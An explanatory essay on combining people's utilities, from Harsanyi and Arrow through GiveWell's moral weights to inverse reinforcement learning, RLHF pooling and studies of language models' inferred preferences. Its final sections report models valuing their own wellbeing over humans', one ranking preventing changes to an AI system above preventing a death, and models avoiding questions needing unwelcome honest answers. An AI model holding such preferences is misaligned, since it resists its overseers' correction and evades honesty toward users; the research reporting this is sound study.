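Suppose a town can build a swimming pool or a library. Amina's utility is 1 for the pool and 0 for the library, and Bruno's is 0 for the pool and 0.5 for the library. If we add these numbers, the pool wins by 1 to 0.5. But the unit of Bruno's scale is arbitrary. If we multiply his utilities by 10, they describe the same choices among gambles, and the library wins by 5 to 1. We cannot work out which calculation to use from people's choices, however many we observe. If we already had society's ranking, we could infer the weight on each person's utility from it, as with taxes and tariffs, but here we are trying to find the ranking.

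One remedy is to give everyone the same range, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. With only the pool and the library, Bruno's utility for the library becomes 1 and the two buildings tie. But adding a cinema that the town cannot afford can change the result. Suppose Amina likes the cinema no more than the library, while Bruno places the library halfway between the pool and the cinema. His utility for the library drops to 0.5 and the pool wins, even though the cinema will never be built. Equal ranges also give one person's choice between agony and relief the same weight as another person's choice between two flavours of ice cream.

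Harsanyi's remedy, from 1953, was to imagine an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming Amina or Bruno, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. To rank the pool and the library, she has to compare being Amina with a pool to being Bruno with a library, and her comparison puts their utilities on one scale. However, another observer might compare them differently, and we couldn't tell from Amina's or Bruno's choices which observer was right.

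Impartial people might not agree to maximise the average. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would protect whoever was worst off. Suppose one policy gives two people 90 and 10 units of wellbeing and another gives them 40 each. Harsanyi's observer would choose the first because its average is higher (50 rather than 40), while Rawls's people would choose the second because the worst-off person gets 40 rather than 10. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, regards both arguments as ingenious thought experiments and does not expect a real society to agree on either rule.

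The weights can also come directly from an ethical view. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) weight people's monetary gains and losses, choosing the weights for fairness rather than deriving them from utilities. For example, a government concerned only with poverty could give a positive weight to people below the poverty line and zero to everyone else. Counting every dollar equally is also an ethical choice, and explicit weights at least let critics see which choice the analyst has made.

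### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Harsanyi thought his theorem gave a new basis for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount, Sen objected that the theorem was hardly relevant to social ethics. John Weymark later developed the objection. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences among gambles, and the proof does not show that they measure how well off people are.

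Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. If two people have 5 units of wellbeing each, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has none, the sum is 3.16. Total wellbeing is the same in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher when wellbeing is shared equally. Someone who ranks outcomes by this sum is a prioritarian rather than a utilitarian, because they give more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

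We cannot tell from people's choices which view the sum expresses. The volunteer who was indifferent between £40 and an even chance of £100 may have thought £40 would do her half as much good as £100. Or she may have thought it would do her only 40 per cent as much good, but disliked taking risks with her wellbeing.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but argue that the theorem is still important because it connects the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions and treats people impartially can be a utilitarian only if they think that 10 units of wellbeing for certain is no better for a person than an even chance of 20 or nothing. The philosopher John Broome has pointed out that this is hard to believe at first sight.

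Broome and Hilary Greaves offer utilitarians a possible reply. Wellbeing may have no natural unit, just as "twice as big" could mean twice as tall or twice the volume. In that case, we could define a gain and a loss in wellbeing as equal when an even chance of either is as good for a person as no change. The sum of utilities would then be the sum of wellbeing by definition. But there are other ways to define the unit, such as asking how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another. If these methods give different results, a utilitarian needs a reason to prefer the definition based on gambles.

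### When only rankings are available

Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1951 how little we can do without comparing people's utilities. He looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive social ranking. He wanted the rule to meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
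- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all three. Majority voting fails because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one councillor ranks the pool first, then the library, then the cinema. A second ranks them library, cinema, pool, and a third ranks them cinema, pool, library. Two councillors prefer the pool to the library, two prefer the library to the cinema, and two prefer the cinema to the pool.

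Sen later proved that knowing everyone's utilities from gambles does not help if we cannot compare them between people. The equal-ranges rule breaks Arrow's second condition, which is why the unaffordable cinema mattered, so it is not an exception. A weighted sum satisfies all three conditions if at least two people have positive weights and nobody has a negative one, but its weights already contain a comparison between people.

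Arrow asked for one rule that would work for any set of preferences. Harsanyi's theorem concerns only one set at a time, so it does not rule out weights that change whenever someone's preferences do. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many sets of preferences, and argued that at least one of Sen's major objections had been answered.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given. When people disagree about the facts, following their unanimous preferences is much harder to defend. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) shows this with an example. An international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a neighbour that is modernising quickly. Everyone in the poor country welcomes the bridge, some because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the rest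 because they expect it to bring a few conveniences and leave that way of life intact.

Suppose the modernisers value a transformation of their country at +1 and a trickle of trade at −1, because small comforts would help the old ways survive. The traditionalists value them at −1 and +1. Having no bridge is worth 0 to everyone. If the modernisers put the chance of a transformation at 80 per cent and the traditionalists put it at 20 per cent, each group expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the bridge. Yet whatever happens, one group will lose as much as the other gains. If they agreed on any probability, they could not both want the bridge.

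Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives the organisation no reason to build. He distinguishes this argument from the democratic principle that governments should do what citizens decide. Under that principle, a unanimous vote for the bridge might give the government the right to build it, even if the vote isn't evidence that the bridge would be good for the country.

Spurious unanimity also undermines Harsanyi's result. If people differ in both their beliefs and their values, a society that maximises expected utility and adopts every unanimous preference must, under some technical conditions, take its probabilities or its utilities from a single person. We can avoid this by deferring to unanimous preferences only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds that agreement about probabilities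 may not be enough. When people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, a related unanimity principle can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes, even if they all hold the same range.

Even a shared belief can be a poor guide. Suppose an urn holds one white ball for every nine black ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. We ask each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, counting zero as even. Both say 10 per cent. Each must have drawn a white ball, because anyone who drew a black one would have said 90 per cent. The number is therefore two, which is certainly even, although both people think that unlikely. In this version of Mongin's example, the right response is to combine their evidence, which their shared conclusion conceals.

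### Which preferences should count

Suppose 1,000 spectators would each gain 1 unit of utility from watching a man's humiliation, and he would lose 500. Simply adding up the utilities would favor humiliating him. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, observes that if we look only at amounts of utility, we cannot distinguish between a starving person's gain from food and his gain from indulging his sadism.

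Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences of this kind. In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot require us to help him hurt another. He would ignore the spectators' malice but still count their other preferences. He also wanted to replace people's actual preferences with those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. The first of these corrections is the same as adding c to what someone would pay.

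If we ignore the spectators' malice, it isn't obvious why we should count a stranger's kindness. The economist Ng would ignore both. This avoids having to decide which concerns for others are respectable, and it fits Bergstrom's finding that a couple's concern for each other's overall wellbeing should not affect whether they rent the larger flat. But it also means ignoring wishes that may matter more to people than their own comfort.

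Malice is also hard to recognise in the data. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses personal preferences that depend on preferences about other people. For example, a buyer might pay more for a house because no immigrants live nearby. An analyst would see only the high price and could easily attribute it to something else, such as the garden.

Correcting choices for error raises the question of who decides what counts as an error. Heath (1988) argues in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* that excluding rash or excited choices makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The charge of inconsistency seems too strong, since a theory can apply to considered preferences without applying to every impulse. But the exclusion does threaten freedom if officials can dismiss any choice they dislike as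 rash.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises the idea that behind people's mistakes there is a rational agent with consistent preferences. If someone's answers differ depending on whether an experimenter asks for a sure sum or a probability, there may be no true answer that one of the methods distorts. The case for correction is strongest when someone has a clear goal and a false belief about how to reach it, like the visitor to London who looked the wrong way before crossing the road.

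### Replacing a charity's values with its recipients'

GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, has to compare preventing deaths with raising incomes. Its unit of value is doubling one person's consumption for a year, and its "moral weights" are the number of these units it assigns to each other outcome. For some years it used the median of weights chosen by its staff. As GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes, it then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people in Kenya and Ghana about their own values, and 1,820 people in extreme poverty took part.

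IDinsight asked people what they would pay, in instalments over ten years, for a medicine that cut the risk of dying in that time from 20 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. The average answer was $204 for a child under five, which implies a value of a statistical life of about $40,800. Dividing by $286, the estimated cost of doubling a poor person's consumption for a year, gives a weight of 143. In a separate set of questions, IDinsight asked people to choose between two programmes for their community, one saving more lives and the other giving more families $1,000 in cash.

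| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing the death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, payments for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, community programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose one grant could either save a young child or double 80 people's consumption for a year. Doubling consumption is worth more under the staff's weights, but saving the child is worth more under either set of survey weights. The survey also reversed the staff's ranking of young children and adults. Saving two adults is worth more than saving three young children under the staff's weights, by 170 to 144, but saving the children is worth more under the weights derived from payments for medicine, by 429 to 236.

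GiveWell moved to a round 100 for both groups rather than simply adopting the recipients' values. It cited the survey and other arguments for valuing health more highly. Later, in 2020, it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on how to value deaths at different ages, and GiveWell (2025) used their answers to set weights of 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old.

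According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, the survey pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities. But GiveWell reported at the time that the new weights had no major effect on its recommendations for 2019. Rough figures in GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* suggest why. A donation of $10,000 might double about 15 people's consumption for a year or prevent two children's deaths from malaria. On those figures, cash would do more good only if preventing a death were valued at less than 7.5 times doubling one person's consumption for a year, and GiveWell's staff already valued it far more highly than that.

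Recipients' actual choices suggest a much lower weight. The Kenyan families who walked further for clean water were giving up at most $769 for each death it prevented. Dividing by the same $286 gives a weight of about 3, which would favour cash. The families may not have known how much clean water protects children, but the survey answers are not reliable either. Only 34 per cent of respondents knew at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000. In an earlier pilot, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, so the more effective vaccine would have implied a value of life about one fifteenth as high. An analyst who defers to recipients therefore still has a large decision to make about which evidence of their values to trust.

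The community questions raise a problem for any weighted sum. About 38 per cent of respondents always chose to save children's lives, even against $10 million in cash transfers, and some said that life was sacred and could not be compared with cash. If these respondents would refuse any amount, no finite weight represents their view, and an average that includes them depends mostly on how many there are. The estimated value of a life was $200,877 in Ghana, where 52 per cent always chose the programme that saved lives, and $14,499 in Kenya, where 24 per cent did, though both estimates were extremely imprecise.

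GiveWell commissioned new pilots in Kenya and India in 2025, partly to test better questions. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the new questions did not make answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh one more child's life. This makes simple confusion a less likely explanation for such answers, though some people may have refused the trade-off because they did not want to seem callous.

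### Inferring a nation's values from its laws

A country's laws might be an alternative to surveys, since its citizens have in some sense already combined their values in them. The US Constitution tasks the government with promoting the "general Welfare" but does not define it. Manski considers whether we could infer its meaning from the Bill of Rights and from the laws that Congress has passed and the Supreme Court has upheld. This might be straightforward if Americans agreed on what the country should try to achieve, but they do not.

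Like tariffs, these laws depend on votes and bargains. A majority that barely cares can outvote a minority with a great deal at stake. There may not even be a consistent ranking to infer, because a legislature with the three councillors' preferences could vote for a pool over a library one year, a library over a cinema the next, and a cinema over a pool the year after.

Economists usually choose a social welfare function themselves, and Manski warns that they sometimes choose one that justifies the policies they already favour. He would like them to find out what people value, including how people think society should combine their preferences. Citizens will disagree about that too. Some might want to add up utilities, others to protect whoever is worst off, and others to minimise the largest loss anyone suffers compared with their own favourite policy. The last two rules don't depend on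 how many people support each policy, so a policy could win whether 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the population supported it. A government that asked citizens to choose among these rules would need another rule to combine their answers. Manski concludes that someone has to make that final judgement without deriving it from anyone's preferences.

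## AI systems that learn values from human choices

A company that trains an AI system on human choices has to decide whose choices to use and how to combine them. It also has to make an assumption about how those choices relate to what people want. That assumption is easiest to see when a system learns by watching one person act.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number to each step or situation, and training pushes a system towards behaviour with the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced in 1998, infers a reward function from behaviour. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a program searches for a reward function under which an expert's recorded behaviour is the best available, and how developers can then train a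 system on that function.

Suppose a delivery rider can reach a customer by 3 minutes of muddy path or 5 minutes of road, and takes the road. To infer anything from this, we need an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The simplest is that the rider always takes the route that is least bad for them in total. If r is how bad a minute of road is and m is how bad a minute of mud is, then 5r is no more than 3m, so a minute of mud is at least 5/3 times as bad as a minute of road.

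However, r = 0 and m = 0 also fit, because a rider who cares about nothing finds every route equally good and could choose any of them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified this as a central difficulty of the method, because a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, and many other rewards usually fit as well. They suggested picking the reward that makes the observed behaviour look as much better than the alternatives as possible. If we restrict each cost to between 0 and 1, this means maximising 3m − 5r, which gives m = 1 and r = 0. This rules out the all-zero reward, but it also implies that the rider doesn't mind the road at all, for which we have no evidence.

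*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no single experiment can rule out the zero reward, because someone with no goals may behave in any way, including exactly like someone who has goals. The paper therefore requires a method to recover an agent's reward only if the agent has goals.

Varying the routes narrows the range of rewards that could explain the rider's choices. If the rider switches to the path when the road takes more than 6 minutes, then 6 minutes of road are as bad as the path's 3 minutes of mud, so a minute of mud is twice as bad as a minute of road. But we could still add 10 points whenever the rider reaches a certain bridge and subtract 10 whenever the rider leaves it. Journeys that cross the bridge would gain nothing overall, so the best route would stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification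 and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that changes of this kind, called potential-based shaping, leave rewards only partly identified. A system trained with the extra points might end a new journey at the bridge, because stopping there avoids the 10-point deduction.

The same paper notes that if people don't choose in the way the method assumes, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be theirs. Suppose the rider underestimates time on the road by a third, and so thinks that 6 minutes is 4. The switch then implies 4r = 3m, which makes mud only 1.33 times as bad as road. An analyst who assumed the rider's estimates were accurate would build a system that chose 5 minutes of road over 3 minutes of mud, at a supposed cost of 5 instead of 6. The rider's true costs are 5 for the road and 4 for the mud. More recordings would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong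 ratio. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot separate a person's errors from their goals using behaviour alone.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about how the world works. The rider may avoid the path because mud is unpleasant or because they believe the path sometimes floods. Both explanations predict that the rider will take the road in winter, but their predictions may differ for a dry summer. Someone who has watched the rider only in winter can give a range of things the rider might do in July, but can't predict which one.

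### Learning from pairwise judgments

Many people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write an ideal answer themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train chat models. The chat model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then adjust the chat model to produce answers that score higher, while limiting how much it changes from the original.

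The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to turn raters' choices into scores. It is the logit model with σ set to 1 and scores in place of expected utilities, so an answer that wins 73 per cent of its comparisons with another scores 1 point higher.

The Bradley-Terry model treats all the raters as one person who sometimes makes mistakes. If raters split 60–40 between A and B, the model gives the same scores whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 60 per cent of people always want A and 40 per cent always want B.

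Suppose 60 of 100 raters each get 1 unit more benefit from answer A, while the other 40 each get 5 units more from answer B. If we can compare benefits between people, B is better overall, because its supporters gain 200 units from it while A's supporters gain 60 from A. But if every rater picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score, so the chat model learns to give A.

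Careless raters would have produced a better result. If each one follows the logit formula, the 60 who prefer A pick it only 73 per cent of the time because their preference is weak, and the 40 who prefer B almost never pick A. A's share falls to 44 per cent and B gets the higher score. The raters' errors contain some information about how strong their preferences are, and a company that pays for more careful judgments may lose it.

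### Pooling as a hidden vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooling raters in this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. When raters see every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win. A can then lose even though the 60 raters prefer it to B. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and the 60 rank the answers A, B, C while the 40 rank them B, C, A.

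| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although everyone thinks C is worse than B and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's second condition forbids this kind of dependence on other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40 per cent and A would win.

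Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters but is missing from the reward model's data. Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. If the reward model's data doesn't include who made each judgment, the model gives answers about the grant a low score, and the chatbot stops mentioning it. This slightly benefits most students, but those who need the grant may lose the chance to afford college.

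The hidden context can also be the instructions raters received. In one dataset from Anthropic, some raters picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues used both kinds of judgment to train a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted. Marking down answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to "jailbreaks", requests worded to get round a chat model's safeguards. The method can reveal disagreement, but people still have to decide what to do about it.

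Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose by pooling different users' choices. They put each user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each user's choices follow the logit formula, where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 10, a user picks an answer worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 about 73 per cent of the time. A training method's "distortion" is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

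If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2, however many users take part. The proof relies on a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose β = 10 and 4.8 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The minority nearly always picks the special answer over an ordinary one, and the majority picks it 47.5 per cent of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. Ordinary answers also split evenly against each other. The special answer gives users five times as much utility on average, but no method can identify it from these comparisons.

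RLHF can do worse than β/2. Its distortion can reach about β even with no limit on how far the chat model may move from its starting point, and it can grow exponentially with β when there is a limit. This happens because the scores fit best for the pairs of answers that raters compare most often. If raters seldom compare two answers with each other, the scores may put them in the wrong order, and the limit may confine the chat model mostly to those two answers.

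Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that raters prefer at least half the time to any other permitted mix. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is about β/2, which no method can avoid. This is a good reason to prefer it where raters disagree strongly, but worst-case bounds don't measure how much utility existing chat models lose.

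### Whose values should count

Even a method with no distortion would maximise average utility only among the people who gave feedback. The college chatbot's raters were mostly well off, so a developer has to decide whether their average utility is the right target.

One option is for the chatbot to serve whoever is using it. It would tell low-income students about the grant without bothering other students with it, and it wouldn't need to combine different people's preferences. The main objection is that users sometimes want things that harm others, such as help faking a family's income on the application. Users' wishes also depend on what they know, and a student who has never heard of the grant won't ask about it.

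The developer could instead maximise the average benefit to everyone affected. Mentioning the grant would then be right if a large gain to a few students outweighed a small annoyance to many. Harsanyi's theorem gives this approach some support, but the developer would still have to decide how much each student counts.

Vincent Conitzer and co-authors argued in 2024 that developers should use social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. A company that announces its rule opens it to criticism, whereas most companies that pooled their raters' choices did not know they were using a Borda count. Every rule has drawbacks, as Arrow's theorem shows, and the choice of rule may decide the result. For example, the grant would lose a majority vote among the chatbot's customers but survive under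 a rule that gave more say to those with most at stake.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argued in 2024 that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects could agree on, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. For example, a good college adviser mentions financial aid whether or not most students want to hear about it, and people with very different values can accept that. This approach seems best for the chatbot. It is less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, whose role is new and covers almost everything, because people may disagree about the norms as much as they disagree about the answers. The developer would then still need a way to combine their views.

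### Recovering utilities from language models

Researchers can apply the same inference to the choices that trained models make. In this work, a model's "preference" is a pattern in its output, which may or may not reflect anything like wanting.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had them choose the one they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a model similar to the logit but with normally distributed errors. More capable models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, and the utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its prizes.

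Some of the utilities were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated one life in Japan as worth roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing as worth more than a middle-class American's. To get such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). Doubling the gap between b₁ and b₂ would therefore turn a rate of ten to one into a hundred to one. The direction of such a bias is easier to believe than its size.

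Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates on behalf of the public. They built the assembly from profiles based on US census data, without real citizens. Training on its simulated choices reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside the training data. This shows that developers can change a model's utilities, but not that they can find out what the public would choose.

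### Whether the recovered utilities are stable

These tests require a model to answer "A" or "B" even when it is indifferent between the two outcomes. Presenting each pair in both orders cancels a bias toward the first option, but other biases can remain, such as a preference for the more familiar phrase. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that Mazeika and colleagues' main results did not replicate when a model could choose neither outcome. In opinion surveys, reversing the response scale or asking for a number instead of words often changed models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

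Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, propose checks that a model should pass before anyone reads its choices as preferences. One is to offer the same option under two labels. A model with no bias towards either label should assign each a probability of one half.

The values a model expresses also depend on the task it is working on. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, either directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61 per cent of outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison of settings, and for a typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Anthropic's Claude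 Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none when writing a news article. An analyst can therefore rely on a finding that a model ranks curing a disease above receiving money, but not on one that it values one life a certain number of times as much as another.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a model has a single preference ranking. They asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Random errors around one ranking can produce an occasional cycle like this, but in nearly every model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more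 cycles than such errors would explain.

A mixture of several consistent rankings often fitted better, just as three councillors with consistent views can produce a cycle when they vote. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb the incompatible values of the many people who wrote their training data. But in their results, it took nearly five rankings to explain the answers of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, about which of two cities has more people, a question with only one correct ranking. Some of the rankings in a mixture may therefore reflect different patterns of error rather than different values.

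### Whether the utilities predict behaviour

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, whichever task they chose. Most models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, choosing them over otherwise similar questions only about 14 per cent of the time. A user would never notice this avoidance in an ordinary conversation, where the model has only one question to answer.

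More capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer. For office tasks, the trend was much weaker and no longer significant once Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position.

A model's utilities may predict its choices without affecting the quality of its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the models' further choices. They then told each model that if its essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

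The models could do better work, since they won 77 per cent of comparisons when told to try hard. They also responded to the sponsor, since their work won only 40 per cent of the time against work with no cause attached when the money would go to a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman tested only writing quality, and a model's values may show up elsewhere. They cite research by Slama and co-authors in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that values can also bias factual estimates. The experimenters asked models to estimate a quantity and promised money to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other.

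Asking a model about its values is no substitute for observing its decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that models' descriptions of their values varied moderately with the wording of the question, while their decisions in concrete scenarios hardly varied. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reported values with their decisions in medical diagnosis. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of disease and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Together, the estimates and decisions implied how much worse the model treated a missed disease than a false alarm. For GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, the implied weights for these errors matched 82 per cent of decisions, while the weights it reported when asked matched only 24 per cent.

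These implied costs also changed with the prompt. Adding a probability should have changed only a model's beliefs, but it also made the models act as if deferring were more costly. This matters to a hospital that has decided whose values its system should serve and wants to state them in the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues told models exactly how to weigh the two kinds of error and the cost of deferring, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. Even with GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting, they moved the wrong way in one case in eight.
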